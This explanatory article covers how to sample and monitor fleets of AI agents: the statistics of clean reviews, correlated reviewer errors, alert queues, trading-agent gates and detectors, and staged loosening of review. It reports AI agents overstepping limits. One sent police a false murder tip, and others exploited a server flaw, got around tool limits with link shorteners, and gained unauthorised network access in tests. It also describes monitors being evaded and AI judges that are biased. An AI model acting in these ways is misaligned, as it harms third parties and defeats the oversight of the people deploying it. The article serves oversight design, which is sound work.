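Suppose reviewers check 1,000 randomly chosen actions and find no faults. If the true fault rate were 0.3 per cent, this would happen only about 5 per cent of the time (0.997^1,000), so they can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 0.3 per cent. More generally, after *n* reviews with no faults, the 95 per cent upper limit on the fault rate is roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

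That limit is less reassuring in a large fleet. If the agents take 200,000 actions a day, a fault rate of 0.3 per cent would mean 600 faulty actions a day. Reviewers would need to check about 30,000 actions and find no faults to lower the limit to 20 a day.

Medical researchers use the same rule when nobody in a drug trial has suffered a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns them not to conclude that the drug never causes it, and advises them to check how thoroughly the investigators looked for it. If reviewers recognise only half of agents' faults, 1,000 reviews that find no fault provide about as much evidence as 500 reviews that would catch every fault, and the upper limit on the fault rate doubles to 0.6 per cent.

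The rule of three is inaccurate for samples smaller than about 30. After five clean reviews it gives an upper limit of 60 per cent, while the exact calculation, 1 − 0.05^(1/5), gives 45 per cent.

### A shared fault in a large fleet

A company might have 1,000 agents that each take 200 actions a day, and reviewers who check 1,000 of these 200,000 actions, or 0.5 per cent. If all the agents share a fault that affects one action in 10,000, the fleet takes 20 faulty actions a day, and the daily sample contains 0.1 of them on average. The fault will take about ten days to appear in the sample, after some 200 faulty actions.

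Ten days is the average wait. There is a 37 per cent chance that the fault won't have appeared by then, and the company would have to wait about 30 days for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it.

The number of faulty actions before the first one enters the sample averages 1/*f*, where *f* is the sampling rate. That is 200 at a rate of 0.5 per cent and 20 at 5 per cent. The number doesn't depend on how common the fault is, because a fault ten times rarer would take ten times longer to find but would do harm ten times more slowly.

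A company can use this to choose a sampling rate. If each faulty action overcharged a customer by $31, the average overcharge in the Raymond James commission case, 200 faulty actions would cost about $6,200. If each sent $4,000 to the wrong account, 200 would cost $800,000, and the company would probably want to sample payments at a much higher rate. It should also allow for any delay between choosing an action and reviewing it, because the fault continues in the meantime.

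To have a 95 per cent chance of catching this fault on its first day, reviewers would have to check about 14 per cent of all actions, or 28,000 a day. At a minute each, that would take about 58 full-time reviewers instead of two.

A larger fleet makes the problem worse if the number of reviews stays fixed. With 10,000 agents and still 1,000 reviews a day, the same fault would again take about ten days to find, but the agents would have taken about 2,000 faulty actions by then.

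On the other hand, one repair can fix a shared fault in every agent. If the 20 faulty actions a day came from 20 unrelated faults, each in a different agent, reviewers would have to find every one. At a sampling rate of 0.5 per cent, each fault would take 200 days to find on average, and finding all 20 would take about two years.

### Faults that affect every agent at once

A shared fault can also have no effect until something triggers it. Suppose a supplier changes the date format on its invoices, and each of the 1,000 agents misreads an invoice and pays it twice within the hour. Months of earlier reviews would not have revealed the fault, because it had never produced a bad action. The day's sample has a 99 per cent chance of including at least one of the 1,000 bad payments, but if reviewers read it the next morning, the money will already have gone.

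Something similar happened without AI agents at the US trading firm Knight Capital in August 2012. The SEC found that the firm had deployed new code incorrectly in its order router, which triggered a defective old function that could not recognise when orders had been filled. In the first 45 minutes, the router sent more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight eventually lost over $460 million. Even a tiny sample of that day's orders would have exposed the problem, but reviewing it that evening would have been far too late to stop them.

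Knight's system also sent staff 97 automated emails identifying an error before the market opened, according to WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*. Nobody acted on them because the firm had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not review them when they arrived.

A company can limit this kind of damage by giving a new model or instruction to ten agents before the other 990. But a gradual release won't help with a dormant fault if the trigger arrives after every agent has the new version.

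### How similar actions shrink a sample

Reading 50 actions from one agent is easier than reading one action from each of 50 agents, because the reviewer has to learn the context only once. But the 50 actions may be similar, so each one adds less new information. Survey statisticians measure this with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of actions reviewed per agent and *ρ* (rho) measures how alike an agent's actions are, from 0 (no more alike than actions from different agents) to 1 (identical). Dividing the sample size by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

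For example, a company might review 1,000 actions by choosing 20 agents at random and reading 50 actions from each. The last column of the table is approximate because it applies the rule of three to the effective sample.

| Correlation within each agent (*ρ*) | Design effect | Effective sample | Highest plausible fault rate if all 1,000 are clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | 5.9 | 169 | 1.8% |
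| 0.2 | 10.8 | 93 | 3.2% |
| 0.5 | 25.5 | 39 | 7.7% |

A correlation of 0.2 is plausible. Khurdi estimated that whether a run caused damage had a correlation of 0.21 across repeated runs of the same task by the same model, though the figure could be quite different for other tasks.

Reviewing one action from each of the 1,000 agents would avoid most of this loss. A simple random sample from the whole fleet also fairly represents the agents' actions that day, even if they all run on the same model. But it may not represent other days well, because agents that share a model also share whatever was unusual about that day's tasks. Suppose the company reviews 1,000 actions a day for 30 days, and actions on the same day have a correlation of just 0.01. The design effect is then about 11, so the company learns about as much about a typical day from the 30,000 reviews as it would from 2,700 independent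 ones.

### When reviewers miss the same faults

A second reviewer can catch faults that the first misses, but helps less when both tend to miss the same ones. If each reviewer misses 10 per cent of faults, and their misses are independent, both will miss a given fault only 1 per cent of the time. If their misses have a correlation of *ρ*, the chance that both miss a fault is *q*² + *ρq*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the share each misses. With *q* at 0.1 and *ρ* at 0.6, that is 0.01 + 0.054, or 6.4 per cent.

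The second reviewer therefore catches only 36 per cent of the faults that the first one missed, instead of 90 per cent. A reviewer who missed 60 per cent of all faults would be slightly more useful if its misses were independent of the first reviewer's, because only 6 per cent of faults would then get past both. A company choosing a second reviewer should therefore care less about its accuracy than about whether it makes different mistakes from the first. This matters most when the reviewers are AI models. *SynthAVE* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.53 between models from the same family, which is not much lower than the 0.6 used here.

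Adding more reviewers of the same kind helps little. The design effect implies that *k* reviewers are worth *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones, which can never exceed 1/*ρ*. At a correlation (*ρ*) of 0.6, nine reviewers are worth about 1.6 independent ones, and a thousand are worth less than 1.7. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found a figure of about 2.2 for nine real models. However, *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that the formula applies to averaging reviewers' errors. A company that wants to know how often every reviewer misses the same fault should measure that directly, for instance by planting faults.

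### False alerts and growing queues

Monitoring software can examine all 200,000 actions, so a fault doesn't have to turn up in a small sample before it can be detected. But when faults are rare, most of the software's alerts will be false, as happens when firms search brokers' email for words on a list. If *p* is the fault rate, *d* the share of faults the software flags and *a* the share of innocent actions it wrongly flags, the share of alerts that are real is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*a*).

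Suppose the software flags 90 per cent of faulty actions and 1 per cent of sound ones. In the fleet with 20 faulty actions a day, it will produce 18 real alerts and about 2,000 false ones, so fewer than 1 per cent of alerts will be real. Detecting every fault would add only two real alerts a day, which would barely change that share.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, did a similar calculation for software that looks for hackers. Axelsson believed that if only a small share of alerts were real, staff would quickly learn to ignore them all, even with time to investigate every one.

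If the fleet's reviewers can handle 1,000 alerts a day and the software produces 2,018, the backlog grows by 1,018 a day. After 30 days it holds about 30,500 alerts, including some 270 real ones, and a new alert at the back of the queue will wait a month. Doubling the number of reviewers then would nearly stop the growth but wouldn't clear the backlog, so new alerts would still wait about 15 days.

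Queues can also build up when capacity looks sufficient, because alerts arrive in bursts. In the simplest model of a queue with random arrivals and one reviewer, the average number of alerts waiting or under review is *u*/(1 − *u*), where *u* is the share of the reviewer's time in use. That average is 4 when the reviewer is busy 80 per cent of the time and 19 at 95 per cent. Overseers therefore need spare time. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* sensibly recommends tracking how long alerts have been waiting, because the number closed each day could be the same whether the oldest had waited an hour or a month.

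Reviewer fatigue is another reason not to flag too many actions. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes for the first 25 actions and then becomes steadily less reliable. When the reviewer received all 125 actions in the test, 57 per cent of the dangerous actions got through, compared with 42 per cent when the reviewer received only the riskiest 64 per cent of actions. This result follows from assumptions about fatigue that Turan did not test on people, and the best share to send depends on how much the reviewer can handle.

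### Why risk-based selection misjudges the overall fault rate

Reviewers find more faults when they concentrate on the riskiest actions, but the fault rate in their sample is then higher than the rate across the fleet. Suppose a fleet takes 200,000 actions a day, of which 10,000 are payments with a fault rate of 1 per cent and the rest are routine actions with a rate of 0.05 per cent. That makes 100 faulty payments and 95 faulty routine actions, an overall rate of about 0.1 per cent. Reviewers who check 900 payments and 100 routine actions will find about nine faults, a rate of 0.9 per cent. If they applied that rate to the whole fleet, they would estimate about 1,800 faulty actions a day instead of 195.

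The company could also make the opposite error by wrongly judging the routine actions safe and never reviewing them. It would then miss their 95 daily faults, however many payments it checked.

The company can correct the estimate by reweighting, which means dividing each fault found by the chance that its action was selected. The reviewers checked 9 per cent of payments, so each faulty payment they found counts as about 11. They checked one routine action in 1,900, so each faulty one counts as 1,900. The estimate is right on average but varies widely from day to day. On about 19 days in 20, reviewers will find no faulty routine actions and estimate about 100 faults across the fleet. On the other days, a single find will raise the estimate to about 2,000. To get a stable estimate, the company would have to combine several months of results or review more routine actions.

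Reweighting is impossible if nobody knows the selection probabilities. *VAT tax gap prediction* (2019), a study of undeclared sales tax in Italy, faced this problem because the tax authority kept its criteria for choosing audits confidential. A company should therefore give every action at least a small chance of selection and record each action's chance when it draws the sample.

The US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service, keeps the two jobs separate. It audits about 15,000 randomly selected tax returns a year to estimate how much tax people fail to report, and targets other returns that look suspicious. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, used its data from 2006 to 2014 to test ways of combining them, with a budget of 600 audits a year:

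| How the audits were chosen | Underpaid tax found | Average error in the overall estimate | Spread of the estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted underpayment | $43.6 million | 16% | 9% |
| Mostly highest predicted, with a random part | $41.3 million | 6% | 8% |
| By risk, with known probabilities and reweighting | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31% |
| Entirely at random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 15% |

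The average error is how far off each method was over many trials, and the spread is how much single trials varied. Adding a random sample removed most of the average error with little downside. Reweighting removed nearly all of it but made any single estimate much less dependable. For a fleet of agents, a separate random sample is probably the better starting point because it is simpler and harder to get wrong.

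### Sampling by model version and task type

A simple random sample includes few actions from a small group of agents, even if that group is the most likely to have a new fault. Suppose ten of the 1,000 agents receive a new model version that gets 1 per cent of actions wrong. They take 2,000 actions a day, 20 of them faulty, but a random sample of the fleet will include only about ten of the 2,000. The chance of catching the fault on the first day is about 10 per cent. If reviewers instead take 300 of their 1,000 daily reviews from the new version, the chance rises to 96 per cent. Detection elsewhere becomes slower, since a fault in the old version would now cause about 280 faulty actions before one was sampled, up from 200.

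The company can divide the sample by task in the same way, reviewing more payments than file searches. It should review some of every combination of version and task, because a new version may be good at one task and bad at another.

Comparing groups of agents can also show reviewers where to look. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) presents a tool that finds actions more common in one group than in others, such as those on a different model or task. In one test, agents faced coding problems they could pass only by cheating. Reviewers using the tool's ranking would have reached the first confirmed case after about four actions, compared with 91 if they had picked at random. In two other tests, the ranking cut the number from 6 to 1 and from 29 to 3.

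The tool works because misconduct is often more common in some groups than in others. A fault that affected every version and every task equally would not make any group stand out, so the company would still need a random sample to find it.

### Blocking irreversible actions beforehand

Sampling actions after they happen is a poor safeguard when a single error is unacceptable. If only 500 of the day's 200,000 actions are irreversible, reviewers could review each one beforehand and still have half their time for sampling. If 20,000 are irreversible, software will have to do most of the blocking.

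Spending limits should apply to the whole fleet as well as to each agent. Even with a cap of $500 a day each, 1,000 agents with the same fault could lose $500,000 in a day.

Delaying actions is of limited use when reviewers sample few of them. Holding every payment for a day gives reviewers time to cancel bad ones, but if they sample only 0.5 per cent of payments, they have about a 10 per cent chance of noticing a fault that causes 20 bad payments that day. The delay is more useful if software checks all the held payments or reviewers sample far more of them.

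Khurdi argues for checking every run at the moment an agent commits a change, because earlier tests miss faults that appear only sometimes. He has not yet built or tested such a check. The SEC took a similar view of Knight Capital. According to Compliance Week, it charged the firm with lacking adequate controls at the point immediately before it sent out orders.

### Stopping rules

A company also needs to decide when a new version has done well enough to move from close review to ordinary sampling. If the company keeps testing until the results look good, the version may pass by luck. Suppose the true fault rate stays at 0.3 per cent and the company tries five times to get 1,000 clean reviews in a row. Each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 23 per cent.

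*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a rule for when to stop testing, based on the chance that the next session will contain a kind of failure nobody has seen before. The rule remains valid however often the tester checks the results. It works like a gambler who starts with $1 and keeps betting that this chance has fallen below a chosen level, such as 10 per cent. The gambler loses money when new kinds of failure appear and gains money when they don't. The tester can stop once the gambler has $20, because there is at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching that amount while the true chance of a new kind of failure remains above 10 per cent.

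Li and colleagues tried this on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, which contained 538 kinds of failure. Reaching the 10 per cent level took an average of 3,045 reliably labelled sessions. They also tried having a cheap AI label the sessions, using reliable labels for a random subset to correct its errors. This required only 896 reliable labels but 8,943 sessions, which would be worthwhile where sessions are cheap and human reviewers are expensive.

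The guarantee applies only if the test tasks resemble later ones or differ in a known way, so the company would have to start again after changing the model or its tools. The rule also counts a misspelt file name and a deleted database as one failure each. Li and colleagues accept that no sampling method can put a limit on the expected harm if an extremely rare failure could do unlimited damage. Even after a million clean reviews, a fleet that takes 200,000 actions a day could still make about 220 faulty ones a year.

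The company needs another rule for pausing the fleet. Suppose reviewers normally find two minor faults in each day's 1,000 reviews. If they pause the fleet whenever they find seven or more, chance alone will cause an unnecessary pause about once every 220 days. If the fault rate rises fivefold, they have an 87 per cent chance of pausing on the first day. Unnecessary pauses will be more frequent if faults come in clusters, so the company should check the threshold against its own records. For something as serious as a payment to a stranger's account, one confirmed case should be enough to stop all the agents from making payments.

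## Experiments and incidents with AI agents

How much review a fleet of agents needs depends partly on numbers that have to be measured rather than derived from probability theory, such as how often different models make the same mistake. Researchers have measured some of these, mostly with exam questions and simulated markets. AI companies have also disclosed cases in which their agents took unintended actions on real websites, including one that the company didn't notice for more than two months.

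### How often models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs of models agreed 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random among the wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the average was 42 per cent, against 13 per cent by chance.

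These comparisons probably exaggerate the problem a little, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and people would also tend to agree on them.

Models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, agreed more often. After allowing for accuracy, though, sharing a developer added only about two percentage points to agreement on the first leaderboard and seven on the second. Buying a reviewing model from a different company may therefore help less than a deployer expects. Accurate models tended to make the same errors regardless of who developed them. In an extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions they both got wrong.

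Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that covers right answers too. Two good models agree on most questions simply because both are right, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected from unrelated models of the same accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A score of 0 means two models agree no more than unrelated ones would, and 1 means they always agree. For example, two unrelated models that each answer 90 per cent of four-option questions correctly would agree on about 81 per cent of them. If two models with that accuracy agree on 91 per cent, their similarity is about 0.5. The measure also uses the probability each model assigns to each option, so a near tie counts differently from a confident answer.

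Goel and colleagues found that leading models' mistakes were becoming more similar as the models improved. If that trend has continued, a company's AI reviewer could catch a smaller share of the remaining errors after the company upgrades both the reviewer and its agents.

### How shared errors bias an AI reviewer

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge, without an answer key, other models' written answers to 8,707 hard questions. All nine gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. Accuracy explained part of this correlation, because the more similar models were often more accurate too. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained.

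One judge, a large Qwen model, marked 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 per cent of a Llama model's. The Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the questions, which had an answer key, scoring 51 per cent to the smaller Qwen model's 41.

Kim and colleagues explain that a model judging another model's answers accepts a wrong answer if it would have given the same one, so it overrates models weaker than itself. It also rejects right answers that it would have missed, so it underrates stronger models. A deployer that used a cheap old model to check a capable new agent could therefore get false alerts about the agent's best work. Kim and colleagues recommend testing each pairing of judge and model against known answers.

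Adding more AI reviewers may not help much either. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3 per cent if the rankings had been unrelated. Some were presumably weak candidates whom any employer would reject. Still, a company that hopes one of its 20 AI reviewers will object to a bad action faces a similar problem, because they may all miss it.

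### Newer evidence, some of it more encouraging

Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and neither tested agents at work. The 2026 evidence is mixed. In Kohli's study, nine AI judges provided only about as much information as two independent ones. Ren and colleagues describe HindsightBench, which tests whether models' knowledge of later events affects how they interpret past economic data. It did in all six of the 2026 models tested.

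Agents that read the same data can also make correlated errors. In another experiment that Ren and colleagues describe, 69 per cent of fake news items reached a trading agent's decision and 26.7 per cent changed the trade. If a firm ran its agents on different models but gave them all the same news feed, they would still share this weakness.

On the other hand, copies of a single model don't all fail at once. Khurdi's correlation for repeated runs of the same task was only 0.21. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) discusses tests in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge on a simulated network, with access to the real internet. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations.

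These results suggest that copies share a tendency to make an error, and that chance or small differences in circumstances determine which of them make it. A single test can therefore easily miss the error. One run of the institute's challenge would have had a 79 per cent chance of showing nothing wrong. Reading two of the 43 logs at random would have given a 38 per cent chance of finding a bad run, and reading ten would have given a 93 per cent chance.

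### A test of compliance controls on trading agents

*TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested compliance controls on AI agents in a simulated stock market. The agents ran on two Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and had legitimate tasks. Some had to buy a block of shares cheaply. Others acted as market makers, who offer to buy and sell the same share and earn the difference between the two prices. The study covered 1,680 sessions of 12 simulated minutes, with one decision by the agent each minute.

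The researchers compared gates, which check orders before they reach the market and can reject them, with detectors, which check orders afterwards and raise alerts. They also gave some agents a one-sentence reminder about proper conduct.

The agents with the buying task triggered no alerts. The market makers triggered 15, all because an agent had traded with itself by placing an order that matched one it already had in the market. The table compares sessions that had no gate to sessions under the stricter of the two gates tested.

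| Model and instructions | Sessions with alerts, no gate | Sessions with alerts, gate | Average lots bought and sold, no gate | Average lots bought and sold, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, task only | 2 of 120 | 0 of 120 | 13.3 | 14.0 |
| Haiku, with reminder | 1 of 120 | 0 of 120 | 10.9 | 10.5 |
| Sonnet, task only | 10 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 22.9 | 18.1 |
| Sonnet, with reminder | 2 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 20.4 | 18.7 |

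The gate stopped all the self-trading but reduced Sonnet's overall trading by about 15 per cent. Most of that reduction seems to have been avoidable. Of the 89 Sonnet orders the gate rejected, only 16 would have been self-trades, while 63 broke a limit on how many prices an agent could quote at once. A gate that blocked only self-trades would probably have worked just as well against the problem these agents had and reduced trading much less.

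The reminder reduced Sonnet's alerts without clearly reducing its trading. Haiku rarely traded with itself anyway, and the reminder reduced its trading with no detectable benefit. Such a reminder may work for one model and not for another, even when the same company makes both. The reminder didn't mention an audit, so the experiment doesn't show whether the prospect of review would deter an agent.

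Sonnet also had alerts in a third of its ungated, task-only sessions, compared with fewer than 2 per cent for Haiku. Sonnet traded more, so it had more chances to trigger alerts, but not enough to explain the gap. Haiku's good record would not have justified keeping the same light review after a firm switched to Sonnet.

### Why no alerts can mean very little

Nandi and colleagues point out that a gate can make a detector useless as a source of evidence. One of their gates capped an agent's waiting orders on each side of the market at twice the normal quantity available at the best price. One of their detectors raised an alert when a group of such orders reached three times that quantity, which could never happen with the gate on. A manager who saw no alerts would learn that the gate was working, but nothing about the agent's intentions or the detector's accuracy. The number of orders the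 gate rejected would be more informative.

Gates also have limitations. A gate that checks each order separately might reject an order for 60 lots but accept six orders for 10 lots each at the same price.

Detectors that follow written rules also did badly against deliberate evasion. A computer search found patterns of suspicious orders that raised no alert in any of 2,400 test sessions. A detector trained on examples caught all 2,400, but it also flagged 15 of 100 sessions by a legitimate market maker. Its training examples came from the same family of patterns that the search used, so it might do much worse against unfamiliar patterns.

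The researchers also asked Sonnet to devise such patterns, and it refused in all 240 rounds. A deployer that wants a model to invent violations to test its monitoring may also be refused, and may need people or ordinary software to write them.

Nandi and colleagues do not claim that their agents complied with the law or that their detectors would work in a real market. They tested two models from one company with one wording of each prompt, and 7 to 8 per cent of sessions were incomplete, which may have biased the comparisons. The same researchers designed the rules, the suspicious patterns and the detectors, so the tests were not independent.

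The experiment also had no human reviewers, the part of the system that failed in many of the brokerage cases. But the agents' sessions cost only $18.60 at list prices, whereas a trial of sampling rates among human brokers might need more than 100,000 people.

### A false tip to the police

On July 18, 2026, an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had asked it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, and one of the pages was about the murder and had a form for witnesses. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" in the area, although the page contained no description.

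Anthropic found Claude's false tip to the police in its test logs on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The company took another nine days to tell the police, who had not known about the tip. The police website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), so a spam filter, rather than supervision of the agent, kept it from wasting detectives' time.

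Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the tip and several other cases. Claude models also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, obtained data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in their own web tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal impact.

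### What would have caught the tip sooner

Preventing the agent from submitting the form would have been better than catching the false tip afterward. Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but Bot Mutiny reports that its instructions did not rule out submitting forms. A brokerage firm would call this a gap in its written procedures. The test software could have blocked every submission to a real website, or sent the agent to copies of the pages, where a false tip would have reached no one.

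If Anthropic had wanted to allow some form submissions, an automatic alert for each one would probably have been the quickest way to find the tip. Software can recognise a submission whatever the form contains. Someone could have read the alert the next morning and phoned the police. The alert would have had to depend on the action and not just the address, because a rule covering only ".gov" addresses would have missed PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com.

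A random sample would probably have missed this run, since reviewers who read 5 per cent of the runs would have had a 5 per cent chance of seeing it. A word list containing "homicide" would have found it, but somebody would have had to foresee that an agent testing web pages might come across a murder investigation.

Anthropic says that most of the behaviour in its report was "persistence", in which Claude cannot complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. Monitoring software could therefore also flag for closer review whatever an agent does after a tool rejects its request. Most agents will probably report the problem or try something harmless, but risky behaviour should be more common after a rejection than in the logs as a whole.

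Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these". This in effect pauses a whole fleet of agents over one kind of fault, which is easier to do when the agents are running tests than when they are handling customers' refunds.

### Searching 481 million transcripts

Anthropic had already searched its logs that summer for more serious incidents. Its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on September 9, covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but somebody had misconfigured the tests and the connection was real.

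Anthropic found three of the cases by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth case, from January. The company came across the missing set in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, picked out 9.2 million of them, or about 2 per cent, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four cases and no others as serious.

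This arrangement works like compliance review at a brokerage, where a word list is followed by a closer reading. People could not have done the second stage by themselves, because at a minute per transcript it would have taken one person about 77 years of full-time work. But Claude was judging Claude, the pairing most likely to suffer from the bias that Goel and colleagues measured.

Finding the four known cases again is some evidence that the search worked, as catching planted violations would be, but it isn't very strong evidence. A search that missed half of all such cases would still have a 6 per cent chance of finding all four. The four also came from tests built by the same outside partner, so they may have shared features that made them more likely to be found together.

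A random sample of the other 472 million transcripts would not have ruled out incidents among them. If people had read 3,000 and found no incidents, they could have been 95 per cent confident only that fewer than about 472,000 of the 472 million contained one.

The false tip was more than seven weeks old when Anthropic published these results, and the company took almost three more weeks to find it. The tip was much less serious than the cases the search was meant to find, and its transcript may not have been among those searched. Either way, finding no misconduct of one kind is weak evidence that other kinds are absent.

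Anthropic has also started checking some actions before they happen. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes software that watches for a model trying to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The software blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. It would have suited the hacking tests well, but it might not have stopped the false tip, because the model in that test was supposed to have internet access.

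Outside evaluators now have more access to the leading AI companies. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that six METR staff would have access much like an employee's, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, 2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which publish independently but work within an agreed scope. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. These arrangements are too new to judge by results. However, the fourth hacking case came to light because Anthropic was preparing to show its records to METR, much as the mismatched country codes at Wells Fargo Advisors came to light because a FINRA examiner asked a question. METR has no power to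 fine Anthropic, and both companies agreed to outside evaluation voluntarily.

### Loosening review in stages

Utah is testing a gradual move from full review to sampling. In October 2026 it approved a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), a physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. From then until the 500th patient, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

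By the rule of three, if the physician finds no errors in the first 100 cases, the true error rate could still be as high as 3 per cent. After 500 cases without an error, the limit falls to 0.6 per cent. A system that makes a serious mistake with one patient in 100 would have a 37 per cent chance of getting through the first 100 patients without one, but less than a 1 per cent chance of getting through all 500. The first stage is therefore mainly useful for stopping bad prescriptions before patients receive them, and most of the evidence about the system's reliability comes from the second.

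The true limits are higher if the physician misses some mistakes, and a bad reaction to a cream may appear only after the review. The physician could follow up with some of the patients later.

In the last stage, the size of the sample matters more than how often the physician draws it. If the system treated 200 patients a week and the physician checked 20, a fault that affected two patients a week would take about five weeks on average to appear in the sample, and by then it would have affected about ten people. That may be tolerable for an unsuitable acne cream, but much harder to accept for a drug that could cause lasting harm.

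The pilot also limits the possible harm by letting the system choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. The list works like a gate on a trading agent, because it prevents the system from prescribing a dangerous pill even if the review becomes careless.

Utah also loosens review based on the number of patients, not the time elapsed. The count would be much less useful if the company could replace the underlying model after the 500th patient and continue with weekly sample reviews.
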